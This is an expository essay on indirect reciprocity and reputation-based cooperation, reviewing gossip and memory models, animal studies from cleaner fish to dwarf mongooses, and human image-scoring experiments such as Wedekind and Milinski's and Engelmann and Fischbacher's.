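Pan and colleagues tested this by simulating agents that could gossip or not and that used one of six strategies for deciding whether to cooperate. *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, from Stanford CDDRL, describes some of them. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors ignore reputations, while "reverse opportunists" cooperate only with agents who don't gossip. Agents tended to abandon these three strategies over time. Opportunists cooperate only with gossipers, which makes gossiping beneficial.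 In our example, if one donor in ten is an opportunist, an agent known as a gossiper gains an extra 0.5 per turn as recipient, so gossiping is worthwhile if the agent loses less than that by doing it.

This part of the explanation shows how self-interest could maintain the flow of information that indirect reciprocity depends on. It is not itself indirect reciprocity, because an opportunist's reason for helping B is not that B has helped others. It requires people to know who the gossipers are, which is easier in a village than among strangers.

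The model is less helpful in explaining why gossip is true. Stanford News (2024) reports that cooperation thrived only when the gossipers' information was accurate. But people might also be generous to a gossiper known to make things up, just to stay on that person's good side. Fear of gossip can therefore reward people for gossiping whether or not they are honest.

Wittek and Giardini (2023), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, doubt that most gossip has much to do with cooperation. They argue that people gossip mainly because they enjoy it, and that gossip affects reputations strongly only when people are thinking about the group's norms. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz and colleagues asked members of a Dutch community to report the gossip they sent and received over ten days. Most of it could be used to judge whether somebody was trustworthy, warm,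 competent or dominant. This is compatible with Wittek and Giardini's argument, because a listener can learn such things from a speaker who only wants to be entertaining. But diaries of gossip don't show how often listeners refuse to help somebody after learning that the person is untrustworthy.

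## How much memory does tracking reputations take?

To help people according to their reputations, a donor has to recognise individuals, notice how they treat each other, keep an up-to-date summary of each person's conduct, and recall it when deciding whether to help. People who hear gossip don't have to see the acts themselves, but they still have to remember what they heard and whom it was about. In most of the models so far, players may misjudge an act or never learn of it, but they don't forget what they know.

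The memory required depends on the kind of reciprocity. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, list what an individual, A, has to remember in each kind. In generalized reciprocity, A only has to remember *what* happened, for instance that somebody was kind. In direct reciprocity, A also has to remember *who* was kind, and in indirect reciprocity, *to whom*. Keeping exact accounts would add *when* and *how much*, but A can rely on a rough attitude instead, such as "B was nice last time". An observer that acts immediately needs hardly any memory, as when a reef fish watches a cleaner fish at work and then decides whether to approach it.

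Suppose that in every round, each member of a group acts once as donor to another member chosen at random. The table shows how many facts A must remember and how many new ones A must learn each round.

| What A keeps track of | Facts in memory, group of 10 | Facts in memory, group of 150 | New facts per round, group of 10 | New facts per round, group of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How each person last treated A** | 9 | 149 | 1 | 1 |
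| **How each person last treated anyone** | 9 | 149 | 9 | 149 |
| **The same, plus the recipient's standing at the time** | 18 | 298 | 18 | 298 |

Watching other people doesn't add to the number of facts A has to store, because each person's latest act replaces the one before. It takes far more attention, but it keeps A's information fresher. In the group of 150, any given person deals with A only about once every 149 rounds, so most of what A knows from direct dealings is old.

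A can halve the load in the last row by judging each donor immediately and storing only the verdict. A then has to recall the recipient's label to judge the donor, so a memory lapse about one person can lead to a wrong opinion of another. Observers who judge from the donor's point of view have the hardest task, because they would have to know what everyone else thinks of each member of the group. That is 81 opinions in the group of 10 and 22,201 in the group of 150.

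### How much do people remember?

Recognising faces seems to be the easy part of tracking reputations. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens, 2011), people in Berlin played the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times with each of 20 computer partners, which had different faces and names. In a surprise test shortly afterwards, participants recognised 99% of the faces, and a week later they still recognised 98%.

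Remembering what each person did last is harder. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, tested this with 216 participants and groups of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners. Each time a partner appeared, participants said whether he had cooperated the last time. They then saw his new choice, which the computer picked at random. They earned five cents for each correct answer.

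Participants misremembered whether a partner had cooperated or defected 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Pure guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the error rates with ten and fifteen partners are about what we would expect if people guessed half the time. They remembered defections no better than cooperation.

Errors became more common as more encounters with other partners came in between. For participants with 10 or 15 partners, Stevens and colleagues fitted the curve

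p = 1 − 0.92(1 + n)^(−0.08),

where p is the probability of an error and n the number of encounters in between. This gives 8% if there are none and 23% if there are nine. In the group of 150, about 148 other acts would come between two acts by the same person, and the curve gives 38%. That is only a rough guess, since nobody in the experiment had more than 15 partners.

The task was harder than everyday life in one way, because the partners acted at random and had no consistent character to learn. But it was easier in other ways, because the delays were short, the groups were small, and participants had nothing to do but remember.

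In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) estimated memory from people's choices rather than by asking what they remembered. The 83 participants they analysed played the Prisoner's Dilemma with up to five partners at a time. The partners were computer programs, but participants believed they were human. The researchers fitted a model in which the memory of a partner's last choice keeps about 64% of its strength from one trial to the next. This leaves 26% after three trials, 11% after five and 1% after ten.

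Participants in the Berlin experiment forgot much more slowly, and were still right about three quarters of the time after nine other encounters. They probably did better because people try hard to recall something when they are paid to, whereas a player during a game may have a faint memory and decide not to rely on it. The figure from Zajkowski and colleagues is probably a better guide to how long a partner's choice influences people than to how long they can recall it.

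### What forgetting does to cooperation

Even rare memory errors reduce cooperation between players using Tit for Tat. Suppose two such players start by helping each other, and each misremembers the other's last act 22.5% of the time. Each helps with a probability of 78% in the second round, 65% in the third and 53% in the sixth. In the long run, they help half the time. If they misremember only one act in a hundred, they still end up helping half the time, but it takes about 34 rounds to fall halfway to that level.

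Stevens and colleagues put the forgetting they had measured into simulated populations in which nine strategies competed. These included Tit for Tat, some more forgiving variants, and "grim trigger", which never cooperates again with a partner who has defected once. Unconditional defectors took over about 83% of the populations and grim trigger the other 17%. Agents cooperated in only 6.2% of interactions, or 12.8% when the simulation used the milder forgetting of participants who had five partners.

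Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the strategies and parameters they chose. Also, when an agent's memory fails, it never registers that it has forgotten something, but recalls the opposite of what happened with no uncertainty.

People often know when they are unsure what a partner did, and this can change how much they cooperate. In the experiment by Zajkowski and colleagues, participants in larger groups copied their partner's last choice less often but cooperated more. The researchers argue that people who can't remember what a partner did fall back on their usual inclination, which on average leaned towards cooperation. Adding a separate tendency to be kinder in larger groups did not improve their model.

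Giving people the benefit of the doubt stops a misremembered act from setting off retaliation, but it also makes a forgetful person easy to exploit. The programs in this experiment had fixed rules and could not multiply by exploiting forgetful partners, whereas defectors in evolutionary models can.

Another memory error is remembering a refusal but blaming the wrong person for it. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models this spillover by letting a player's experience in one game affect decisions in another. Cooperation then becomes harder to maintain and requires more forgiveness, especially in densely connected groups. Tit for Tat is too unforgiving to sustain cooperation under these conditions. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models a similar error, in which players remember two outcomes correctly but mix up which game each came from.

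In indirect reciprocity, forgetting makes a good record less valuable. If donors misremember a share p of recipients' last acts, someone who helped last time receives help with probability 1 − p, and someone who refused receives it with probability p. Helping therefore brings in an extra b(1 − 2p) on average. In our running example, this is 2.75 at the error rate for ten partners and about 1.2 at the rate the curve implies for a group of 150. Helping costs 1, so it would still be barely worthwhile in the larger group.

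Disagreement may be the more serious problem, because people forget different things. If Alice and Charlie each misremember 22.5% of last acts independently, they will disagree about 35% of the people they both know. Rules that depend on the recipient's reputation then have all the problems of private assessment, unless Alice and Charlie share what they remember.

### How to remember less

A general impression of somebody is more reliable than a memory of their last act. If a person helps four times out of five, an observer who goes by the last act will consider them bad 20% of the time, but one who goes by the majority of the last five acts will do so only 6% of the time. Instead of remembering all five acts, an observer can keep a running score, which requires just one number per person. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, sorting partners into types instead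 of tracking every choice.

It isn't clear how much history is worth keeping. According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), earlier models suggest that longer memory helps direct reciprocity, even when the benefit of help is not much greater than its cost. But theorists can't test this thoroughly because there are too many possible strategies. A strategy based on both players' last three choices must specify a response to each of 64 possible histories, so there are 2⁶⁴ such strategies, or about 18 billion billion, even if none of them respond randomly.

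In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with anonymous, randomly chosen partners. Before each choice, the students saw what they and their current partner had done in their last few encounters. The number of encounters shown varied by group, from zero to four. Cooperation fell to about 10% among students who saw none and peaked at about 60% among those who saw two, which was significantly higher than among those who saw four.

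Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. Students who saw a longer record were less likely to betray a partner who had always cooperated. But a longer record is also more likely to contain a defection, and defections influenced the students more than cooperation did. Since the screen showed the record, the experiment measured how people use a record, not how much they can recall. It suggests that some forgetting can be useful, because old defections stop counting against a partner.

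Another way to save effort is to remember only the exceptions. If 15 people in a group of 150 are cheats, A can memorise those 15 and treat everyone else as good. Volstorf and colleagues found evidence for this by varying how many of the 20 partners were defectors. Participants remembered defectors better when there were only four of them, cooperators better when there were only four of them, and both equally well when there were ten of each. The pattern was the same a week later. This counts against the idea that people have a special memory for cheats, although both ideas predict that people will remember cheats better when cheats are rare.

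Observers can also use simpler rules. *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) measures the complexity of an assessment rule by the number of conditions in the shortest logical description of who counts as good.

| | A donor is good if they... | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | helped | 1 |
| **Simple standing** | helped, or met a bad recipient | 2 |
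| **Stern judging** | helped a good recipient, or refused a bad one | 4 |
| **Judging (L8)** | helped a good recipient, or were good already and refused a bad one | 5 |

They then simulated all 65,536 fourth-order rules, which also consider the recipient's *previous* reputation. The benefit and cost were the same as in our example. Stern judging produced cooperation in more than 90% of interactions, and none of the more complex rules did better. Simple standing, which does well against simpler strategies, no longer produced high cooperation once players could also use the recipient's previous reputation. Stern judging still did best when using complicated strategies reduced players' payoffs.

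Remembering longer histories therefore seems to add little, but the measure doesn't count the work of tracking recipients' reputations. The simulations also assumed that one bystander judged each act and everybody else adopted the verdict. This kind of public assessment suits stern judging.

Partner choice can remove the need for second-order information. In Roberts's 2015 model, a donor considers randomly drawn group members until it finds one whose last act was to help, or until it has made about as many draws as the group has members. The benefit of receiving help was only twice the cost of giving it. With random pairing, image scoring produced cooperation 52% of the time and standing 85%, but with partner choice both reached 96%. Knowing whether an earlier refusal was justified no longer made a difference, because donors rarely had to refuse help.

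In principle, a choosy donor also has less to remember, because it only needs to know of one member who has helped recently, rather than the record of every member it might meet. Roberts's model doesn't test this, because its donors could look up everyone's score. Partner choice worked almost as well in groups of 10 as in groups of 100, but cooperation fell to 71% in groups of four, where there was often nobody suitable to choose. When Roberts let choosiness evolve, about half the population became choosy and cooperation averaged 88%.

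### When is first-hand experience enough?

If first-hand experience is enough to sustain cooperation, people don't need to watch everyone else. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and indirect reciprocity using a framework in which players take notice of other people's dealings with probability λ. Players with λ = 0 consider only how a partner has treated them, while those with λ = 1 give equal weight to everything they see the partner do.

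The original version of the framework covers only the donation game. Players always approve of help and forgive some refusals, as in generous scoring. Let δ be the probability that the same two players will meet again. Cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing strategy, if

δ ≥ c/b when players use only first-hand experience,

δ ≥ c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)] when they use everything they see,

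where n is the size of the group and ε the probability that a bystander misreads an act.

In our example, first-hand experience is enough to sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting again is at least 20%. If bystanders watch every act and misread one in ten, players who use everything they see need a chance of only 3.4% in a group of 10 and 0.2% in a group of 150. First-hand experience works at a lower chance of meeting again only if bystanders misread more than 40% of acts. If people misread their own dealings just as often, it loses even this advantage, and indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation wherever cooperation is possible at all.

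However, we can't tell from these thresholds which kind of reciprocity is more likely to evolve. In simulations of the same model, indirect reciprocity led to more cooperation when players interacted only a few times. Direct reciprocity did better when they interacted many times, even if bystanders never made mistakes, because it was better at displacing defectors.

Suppose one person in ten is a conditional cooperator who forgives a fifth of refusals, and everyone else defects. If the cooperators judge others only by first-hand experience, they always help each other, errors aside. If they judge by everything they see, they also see each other refuse to help defectors, so they help each other only about 37% of the time. That makes it harder for their strategy to spread. This is a long-known weakness of image scoring. First-hand experience avoids it because cooperators judge others only by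 how those others treated them.

Hübner and colleagues extend the framework to all two-player social dilemmas. They prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or any mixture of the two, even if people disagree about reputations. In games other than the donation game, players generally also have to remember what the other person did in a partner's last encounter. As with generous scoring, players who deviate earn the same as everyone else and can spread by chance, so the result doesn't contradict Murase and Hilbe's proof about independent opinions.

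In practice, people often use both sources and ignore outside information they don't trust, according to research summarised in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024).

When agents forget, second-hand information can work better than first-hand experience. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 240 agents who played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a random network and copied successful neighbours. Tit for Tat players usually took over if they remembered perfectly, even in large populations. When they sometimes forgot, they lost their lead to agents who used "connected reciprocity", treating a partner as that partner had last treated somebody they both knew. Agents who used information from any of the partner's contacts did less well, and stern judging always died out.

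When Tit for Tat players forgot, populations ended up cooperating only about half the time or not at all. The contest was uneven because only the Tit for Tat players forgot. Connected reciprocators always knew what their partner had last done to a shared contact, so we can't tell from the simulation whether they would still have won with equally poor memories.

First-hand experience is more reliable when people see a few partners often. In Righi and Takács's model, as in most, agents play with all their neighbours equally often, but real people spend much of their time with a small part of their network. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018) found in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting* that such uneven contact can offset some of the harm forgetting does to cooperation. Someone with 150 acquaintances who deals mainly with five of them is in much the same position as the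 Berlin participants with five partners, who correctly remembered about nine in ten of their partners' last acts.

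## Do other animals help those they have seen helping?

Without language, an animal can learn about others only from its own dealings with them or by watching. It practises indirect reciprocity if it sees B help C and then helps B at its own expense. Few experiments cover all of this at once, so it is easier to look for four things separately:

1. A bystander notices how one individual treats another and behaves differently as a result.
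2. The bystander prefers individuals that help to those that refuse or cheat.
3. The bystander gives something up to help the helper.
4. Individuals behave better when a bystander is watching.

An animal might prefer helpers only because they make useful partners, so the best evidence of indirect reciprocity is an animal giving something up to reward a helper. We would also expect animals to behave better in front of an audience wherever a good reputation brings rewards, though this isn't strictly part of the definition.

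The table shows how several species do. A dash means that the experiments described below did not test the point.

| | Notices | Prefers helpers | Pays to reward them | Behaves better when watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleaner fish and their clients** | yes (clients) | yes (clients) | no | yes (cleaners) |
| **Chimpanzees** | in some studies | mixed | – | no |
| **Bonobos** | yes | no, and sometimes prefer hinderers | – | – |
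| **Capuchin monkeys** | yes | avoid those who refuse to help | – | – |
| **Tonkean macaques** | no sign | no | – | – |
| **Dogs** | yes | mixed | – | – |
| **Wolves** | yes | no | – | – |
| **Asian elephants** | no sign | no | – | – |
| **Rats** | – | – | pay, but help strangers regardless of record | – |
| **Dwarf mongooses** | yes | yes | perhaps | – |

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The strongest evidence comes from the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about 10 centimetres long that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. Clients visit the cleaner's small territory and let it inspect them. But cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin than the parasites on it. Biologists call eating mucus cheating because it harms the client, which often jolts visibly when bitten. A cleaner has between 800 and 2,000 interactions a day, many of them in front of other potential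 clients.

Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested whether clients use what they see when choosing a cleaner. They put a client in the middle of a tank, with a cleaner and a model of a client fish on each side. They smeared mashed prawn on one model, so its cleaner fed from it for about four minutes of a ten-minute trial and seemed to be cooperating. The other model had no food, and its cleaner mostly ignored it. The client could watch both cleaners through one-way mirrors. They ran the experiment in two successive years with 14 clients each time, and in both years the clients spent significantly more time near the cleaner that seemed to be cooperating. However, the other cleaner was idle rather than cheating, so the clients may just have been drawn to a busy cleaner.

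A second experiment tested whether cleaners behave better when their next client can see them. Bshary and Grutter replaced the clients with plates that they could pull away with a lever. Each plate held two fish flakes, which stood for parasites, and two pieces of prawn, which stood for mucus and which cleaners prefer. The cleaners first learned that a plate stayed in place while they ate flakes but disappeared as soon as they ate prawn. They then faced two plates at once. For 12 cleaners, eating prawn from one plate made both disappear, as if the second client had been watching. For another 12, each plate disappeared only when the cleaner ate prawn from that plate.

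When the second plate stands in for an onlooker, a cleaner that eats two flakes and a piece of prawn from the first plate gets three items and then nothing more. If it eats only the two flakes and leaves the prawn, it can then eat two flakes and a piece of prawn from the second plate, for a total of five items. Cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 out of 20 trials when the second plate stood in for an onlooker, and 1.5 out of 20 when it didn't. They had clearly learned something about the second plate, but even after practice they used the best strategy in only about a third of trials.

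Pinto (2015), in *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, points out that this might be an ordinary feeding puzzle that any fish could learn to solve. To rule this out, Pinto and colleagues (2011) ran experiments with real clients. In one, a bystander could watch two cleaners, one with a client that had parasites and one with a client whose parasites the researchers had removed. Cleaners spent a median of 31 seconds on clients with parasites and 0 seconds on the others. But more cleaning also meant more cheating, and clients with parasites jolted about five times as often as those without. Bystanders avoided cleaners they had seen cheat.

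In the other experiment, each cleaner met the same client twice, once with a bystander in view and once without. Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaners perform better in front of an audience* reports that clients jolted less often when a bystander was present. The cleaners improved immediately, without any training. Scientific American's *Good cleaners* adds that they came from the wild, so they may well have learned to do this before capture. In later experiments, Pinto found that cleaners treated their current client better when the bystander was more valuable to them.

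Some cleaners exploit their audience. Pinto summarises field observations that Bshary published in 2002, in which certain cleaners bit larger clients unusually often but gently stroked small fish that lived nearby with their fins. A cleaner can't feed while stroking, but the stroking seems to attract larger fish, which the cleaner then bites. In the Egyptian Red Sea, 5 of 47 cleaners were frequent biters, and about half of their interactions with small residents consisted only of stroking. After such an interaction, the next one ended with a jolt 70% of the time, compared with the 55% expected by chance.

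This is a weakness of judging by a single recent act. The cleaner earns a good image by giving up a small meal, then uses that image to get a larger meal. The cleaner need not be doing this deliberately. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) report in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that injecting cleaners with the hormone cortisol can produce the same pattern.

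Not every cleaner responds to an audience. During a four-month project in 2009, researchers used the same kinds of plates and food as in earlier studies but failed to reproduce those studies' findings about cleaners' cooperation. Binning and colleagues describe the audience effect as typical of cleaners from reefs with many cleaners and many kinds of client. This makes sense if cleaners learn from experience, because a cleaner with few potential clients nearby has fewer chances to learn that cheating drives bystanders away.

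### Why this is partner choice

Cleaner fish and their clients meet three of the four conditions, but the clients don't sacrifice anything to reward good cleaners. A client that chooses a gentle cleaner loses its parasites and keeps its mucus. The cleaner's meal is a by-product of the client's own interest in being clean. Pinto calls this "indirect pseudoreciprocity", which is a form of partner choice.

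A client does best to choose the better cleaner even if nobody is watching, whereas a donor in the donation game does best to refuse everybody if the decision will never become known.

Cleaners and clients also have fixed roles. About 85% of client species are harmless to cleaners and cannot cheat them, so cleaners have no reason to track these clients' reputations. Unlike donors in the donation game, these clients have no reputation to protect.

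Clients also need hardly any memory, because they react immediately to what they see. According to earlier fieldwork that Bshary and Grutter cite, clients almost always let a cleaner inspect them if they have just seen its last interaction end peacefully. They do so less often if they saw nothing, and least often if they saw a conflict. Cleaners don't need a sophisticated understanding of reputation either, because their many daily interactions give them plenty of chances to learn that they eat more if they don't bite while other clients are nearby.

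### Apes and monkeys

Experiments with apes usually involve people. The ape watches one person give food to a beggar and another refuse, then chooses which of the two to approach. *Investigating Indirect and Direct Reputation Formation in Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* (Jim, Range and colleagues, 2021) reviews three such studies.

Russell, Call and Dunbar (2008) tested 17 chimpanzees and found that they preferred the generous person. The orangutans, bonobos and gorillas in the same study showed no significant preference. Herrmann and colleagues (2013) tested 103 chimpanzees and found the same preference. Orangutans also showed it this time, but bonobos still did not.

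Subiaul and colleagues (2008) found no preference for generous people among seven chimpanzees that had watched people deal with other people. Of four chimpanzees that watched people deal with another chimpanzee, three chose the generous person on the first trial. This suggests that apes may pay more attention when one of their own kind is involved, but the evidence is weak, because four animals choosing at random would do at least this well 31% of the time.

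In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) showed four chimpanzees and 16 students short clips of people, apes and other animals interacting without food, for example by grooming, playing or fighting. After each clip, the subjects touched one of the two individuals on the screen. The researchers found no evidence that chimpanzees and humans chose differently, and argue that the two species see helpful behaviour in similar ways but act on it differently. However, four chimpanzees are too few to rule out a modest difference. Subjects may also have touched the individual that caught their attention rather than the one they would like as a partner.

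Chimpanzees don't seem to improve their behaviour for an audience. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate was watching, whereas five-year-old children shared more and stole less in front of another child.

Some monkeys judge people by how they treat others. Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer in the hill paradigm*, cite studies in which capuchins, squirrel monkeys and marmosets were biased against people who had exchanged things unfairly with someone else. Capuchins were also biased against people who had refused to help. These results go further than most of those from apes, but they show only whom a monkey prefers to deal with, not whether it would give anything up to reward a fair person.

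### The hill test

Developmental psychologists designed the hill test to find out whether babies prefer helpers. The baby watches a character, often just a shape with eyes, try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene, a helper pushes the climber to the top, and in another, a hinderer pushes it back down. The baby then chooses between the helper and the hinderer.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported that babies preferred the helper, and several later studies with different scenes supported this. But other researchers failed to replicate the result, and in 2025 a large multi-laboratory study found no significant preference in infants under 10 months. Babies may develop this preference later, but the hill test is no longer good evidence that they have it in their first months.

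Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed bonobos animated shapes and found that the bonobos preferred a shape that hindered another to one that helped. The bonobos also preferred the hinderer when human actors replaced the shapes, so the result wasn't just due to the animation. In a further experiment, they preferred a shape that pushed another out of its place to the one that gave way. Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos saw the hinderer as dominant, and dominant individuals make valuable allies. Bonobos may therefore learn a lot from watching others without looking for helpfulness. If bystanders reward dominance instead, their choices would give others no reason to help.

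Hirel and colleagues repeated the bonobo experiment with 12 Tonkean macaques, a tolerant species of monkey that also keeps track of relationships between others. After watching the videos, each macaque made four choices between paper cut-outs of the two characters. The macaques chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, close to the even split expected by chance. They also showed no clear preference in a control version, in which the climber was a circle without eyes.

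This result rules out a strong preference but not a mild one. If we treat the 48 choices as independent, the macaques would have had to choose the same character at least 32 times for the result to be statistically significant. If macaques actually preferred helpers 60% of the time, only about one experiment in five would reach that number.

The macaques may also not have understood the videos. They looked at the screen only about 40% of the time, even though the experimenter called them or showed them food when they looked away. Hirel and colleagues also doubt that the macaques recognised the moving shapes as living things, or connected them with the paper cut-outs. Besides, the macaques got the same piece of banana whichever character they chose.

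### Dogs, wolves and elephants

Dogs seem more promising, since they have lived alongside people for thousands of years and many depend on people for food. Early experiments found that dogs preferred a generous person after watching that person feed somebody else. But in several of them, the generous person was always in the same place, so the dogs may have been returning to that place rather than choosing the person.

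In *Wolves and dogs fail to form reputations of humans*, Jim, Plohovich and colleagues (2022) tested whether the animals preferred a person they had seen being generous. Nine wolves and six dogs, all hand-raised and living in packs, watched one woman feed a familiar pet dog and another refuse to. Neither species preferred the generous woman as a group, even after dealing with both women themselves. But the wolves paid more attention to the generous woman while she was feeding the dog, so they had noticed a difference, though it did not affect their choices.

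Jim, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 40 pet dogs. Twenty of them watched a generous woman and a selfish woman each interact with another dog six times, and everybody swapped sides halfway through. The other 20 saw the women make the same movements with no dog there. All 40 also interacted directly with a different pair of women and then chose between them up to 12 times. The dogs didn't prefer the generous woman after watching or after direct experience, and older dogs did no better than young ones.

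Only three dogs significantly favoured one of the women they had dealt with, and one of these favoured the selfish woman. But 15 of the 40 dogs usually went to the same side, and ten of these preferred the right, where there was more shade. Leaving out these 15 dogs did not change the results.

Dogs may be better at avoiding unhelpful people than at finding helpful ones. Jim and Marshall-Pescini describe an experiment by Chijiiwa and colleagues (2015) in which dogs avoided a person who had refused to help their owner, but did not prefer a helpful person to a neutral one. Avoidance alone would give people who want a dog's company a reason not to refuse. However, Jim and Marshall-Pescini suspect that this experiment, too, failed to control for where people stood.

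Jim, Range and colleagues found no sign that captive Asian elephants in Thailand judged people by their conduct, although elephants live in complex societies and cooperate a great deal. In the first experiment, an elephant and a person had to pull both ends of a rope at once to bring food within reach, and one person cooperated while another did not. In a second, simpler experiment, one person gave food and another withheld it. In both, the elephants watched another elephant deal with the two people before choosing between them. They showed no reliable preference after watching or after dealing with the people themselves.

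Wild African elephants, however, distinguish between groups of people. They show more fear of clothes that smell of Maasai men, who sometimes spear elephants, than of clothes worn by Kamba farmers, who rarely threaten them. Even elephants with no known experience of spearing react this way. They might have learned it from other elephants, but nobody knows. In the Thai experiments, the two people differed in the colour of their clothes and in a phrase they spoke, but elephants may not use these cues to tell people apart. Jim and colleagues recommend that future tests make more use of elephants' other senses.

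### Rats and mongooses

Experiments with rats come closer to a reward that takes effort, because a rat can work for another's benefit. Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that brought food to a neighbour but not to themselves. The rats pulled more often for a stranger if other rats had recently pulled for them.

This is generalized reciprocity. The rat knew nothing about the stranger's past, so a stranger that had always refused to help would have received just as much help. Such behaviour can spread help through a group, but it gives an individual no reason to build a good reputation.

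Kern and Radford (2018) studied wild dwarf mongooses, which take turns watching for predators while the rest of the group looks for food. A mongoose on guard makes a distinctive call. For three hours, Kern and Radford played recordings of one group member's guard calls to make it seem to be on guard more than it was. That evening, the others groomed it more than they did on days when the researchers had played its foraging calls. They also groomed it more than they groomed a comparable group member whose guard calls the researchers had not played.

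The mongooses noticed a helper, remembered it for hours and spent time grooming it. But a guard protects the whole group, so the groomers may have been repaying help they themselves had received, which is direct reciprocity. They could also have been grooming to stay on good terms with a useful guard. To show indirect reciprocity, researchers would need to see a mongoose groom a guard that had protected only others and was unlikely to protect the groomer in future.

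### Missing ability or poor tests?

Researchers often suspect their methods when they find no effect, and in several of these cases they have good reason to. Jim and Marshall-Pescini's dogs did not prefer the woman who had just fed *them*, although dogs in several other studies did learn from direct experience. If dogs don't show in a test what they have learned first-hand, we can't conclude much from the same test about what they learn by watching. The pet dogs were not hungry, and friendly strangers are part of their everyday lives. Many have probably also learned that someone who refuses a treat may hand one over later.

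Animals may also approach a person for reasons other than liking them, so counting approaches or touches may not show whom they prefer. Jim and Marshall-Pescini mention an experiment in which horses watched videos of people treating another horse well or badly, then touched the unfriendly person more than the friendly one. The researchers interpreted this as an attempt to appease the unfriendly person.

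But we should scrutinize the successes as closely as the failures. The early dog results had a simpler explanation, and a preference found in small groups of infants did not appear in a much larger sample. Even learning from direct experience can be slow. According to Jim and Marshall-Pescini, four of Subiaul's seven chimpanzees learned to reliably choose a generous person they knew, but only after 32 to 184 training trials. Another did not maintain the preference, and the other two never passed the training. Some animals may be poor at forming this kind of reputation, at least for people.

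The results from cleaner fish suggest that what an animal needs to know in daily life matters more than the size of its brain. A client on a reef has to choose cleaners many times a day and loses mucus when it chooses badly, whereas a chimpanzee in a zoo rarely has to decide which of two strangers to beg from. Pinto similarly argues that we should explain cleaners' abilities by the problems they face on the reef. If so, experiments with human strangers may be a poor test of how well chimpanzees judge other chimpanzees.

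Better versions of these tests would still not settle whether animals help those they have seen helping, because in most of them the animal chooses between people who might feed it. Even a perfect score would be evidence of partner choice. A version of the rat experiment could come closer to an answer. A rat would watch one neighbour pull food for a third rat and another refuse, then have the chance to pull for each of them without getting anything itself. If it worked harder for the helper, with no past favours to repay and no prospect of meeting the helper again, it would be spending effort to reward help given to another rat.

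## Do people help strangers because of their record?

Researchers can test whether people will pay to help a stranger who has helped others, which nobody has yet tested in rats. Wedekind and Milinski (2000) ran the first such test in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. They divided Swiss students into eight groups of about ten. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *'Science': An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000) gives the total as 79 students. In each of six rounds, every student acted once as donor and once as receiver. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the receiver got 4.

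Before deciding, the donor saw every choice the receiver had made as a donor. Wedekind and Milinski told the students that nobody they helped would be able to repay them. The students played under pseudonyms and collected their money anonymously, so they couldn't return favours after the game either.

In seven of the eight groups, the players who received money had a higher average image score than those who received none. If donors had ignored the scores, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 4% of the time. Milinski adds that students who seldom gave money gave only to receivers with very high scores.

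However, everyone could see what the donors did, so a student might have given money to earn a good score and attract help later. This motive doesn't explain why donors preferred high scorers, since giving to anyone raised the donor's score by the same amount. But the result doesn't show how many people would help a generous stranger if helping did nothing for their own reputation.

### When helping doesn't go on record

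Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, tested this question by giving only half the players a public record at any time. They ran five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. In each of 80 rounds, a computer paired the students at random, and the donor in each pair could give up 6 points to give the recipient 15. Half the students had a public record in the first 40 rounds and the other half in the last 40. The record showed how often a player had helped in their last five turns as donor.

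The table shows how often donors helped. The first column includes only recipients with a full record of five decisions.

| | Recipient has a public record | Recipient has no public record |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor has a public record** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor has no public record** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own decision went on record, so roughly half of the help they gave on record seems to have been meant to build their reputation. But even donors with no public record favoured helpful recipients. They were 10 to 19 percentage points more likely to help for each additional time the recipient had helped, depending on the session. These donors had nothing to gain from favouring helpful recipients, so their preference is the clearest laboratory evidence of indirect reciprocity.

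Donors whose decisions went on record paid less attention to the recipient's record, and for them the increase was only 6 to 12 points. They may sometimes have protected their own score by helping ungenerous people, which is the problem with image scoring that theorists had pointed out.

Students also seemed to know how good a record they needed. The most common public record was four helpful decisions out of five, and it was also the most profitable in every session. Students with a perfect record earned less, because donors didn't reward them enough to make up for the extra cost. When nobody could see students' records, the most common record was no help at all.

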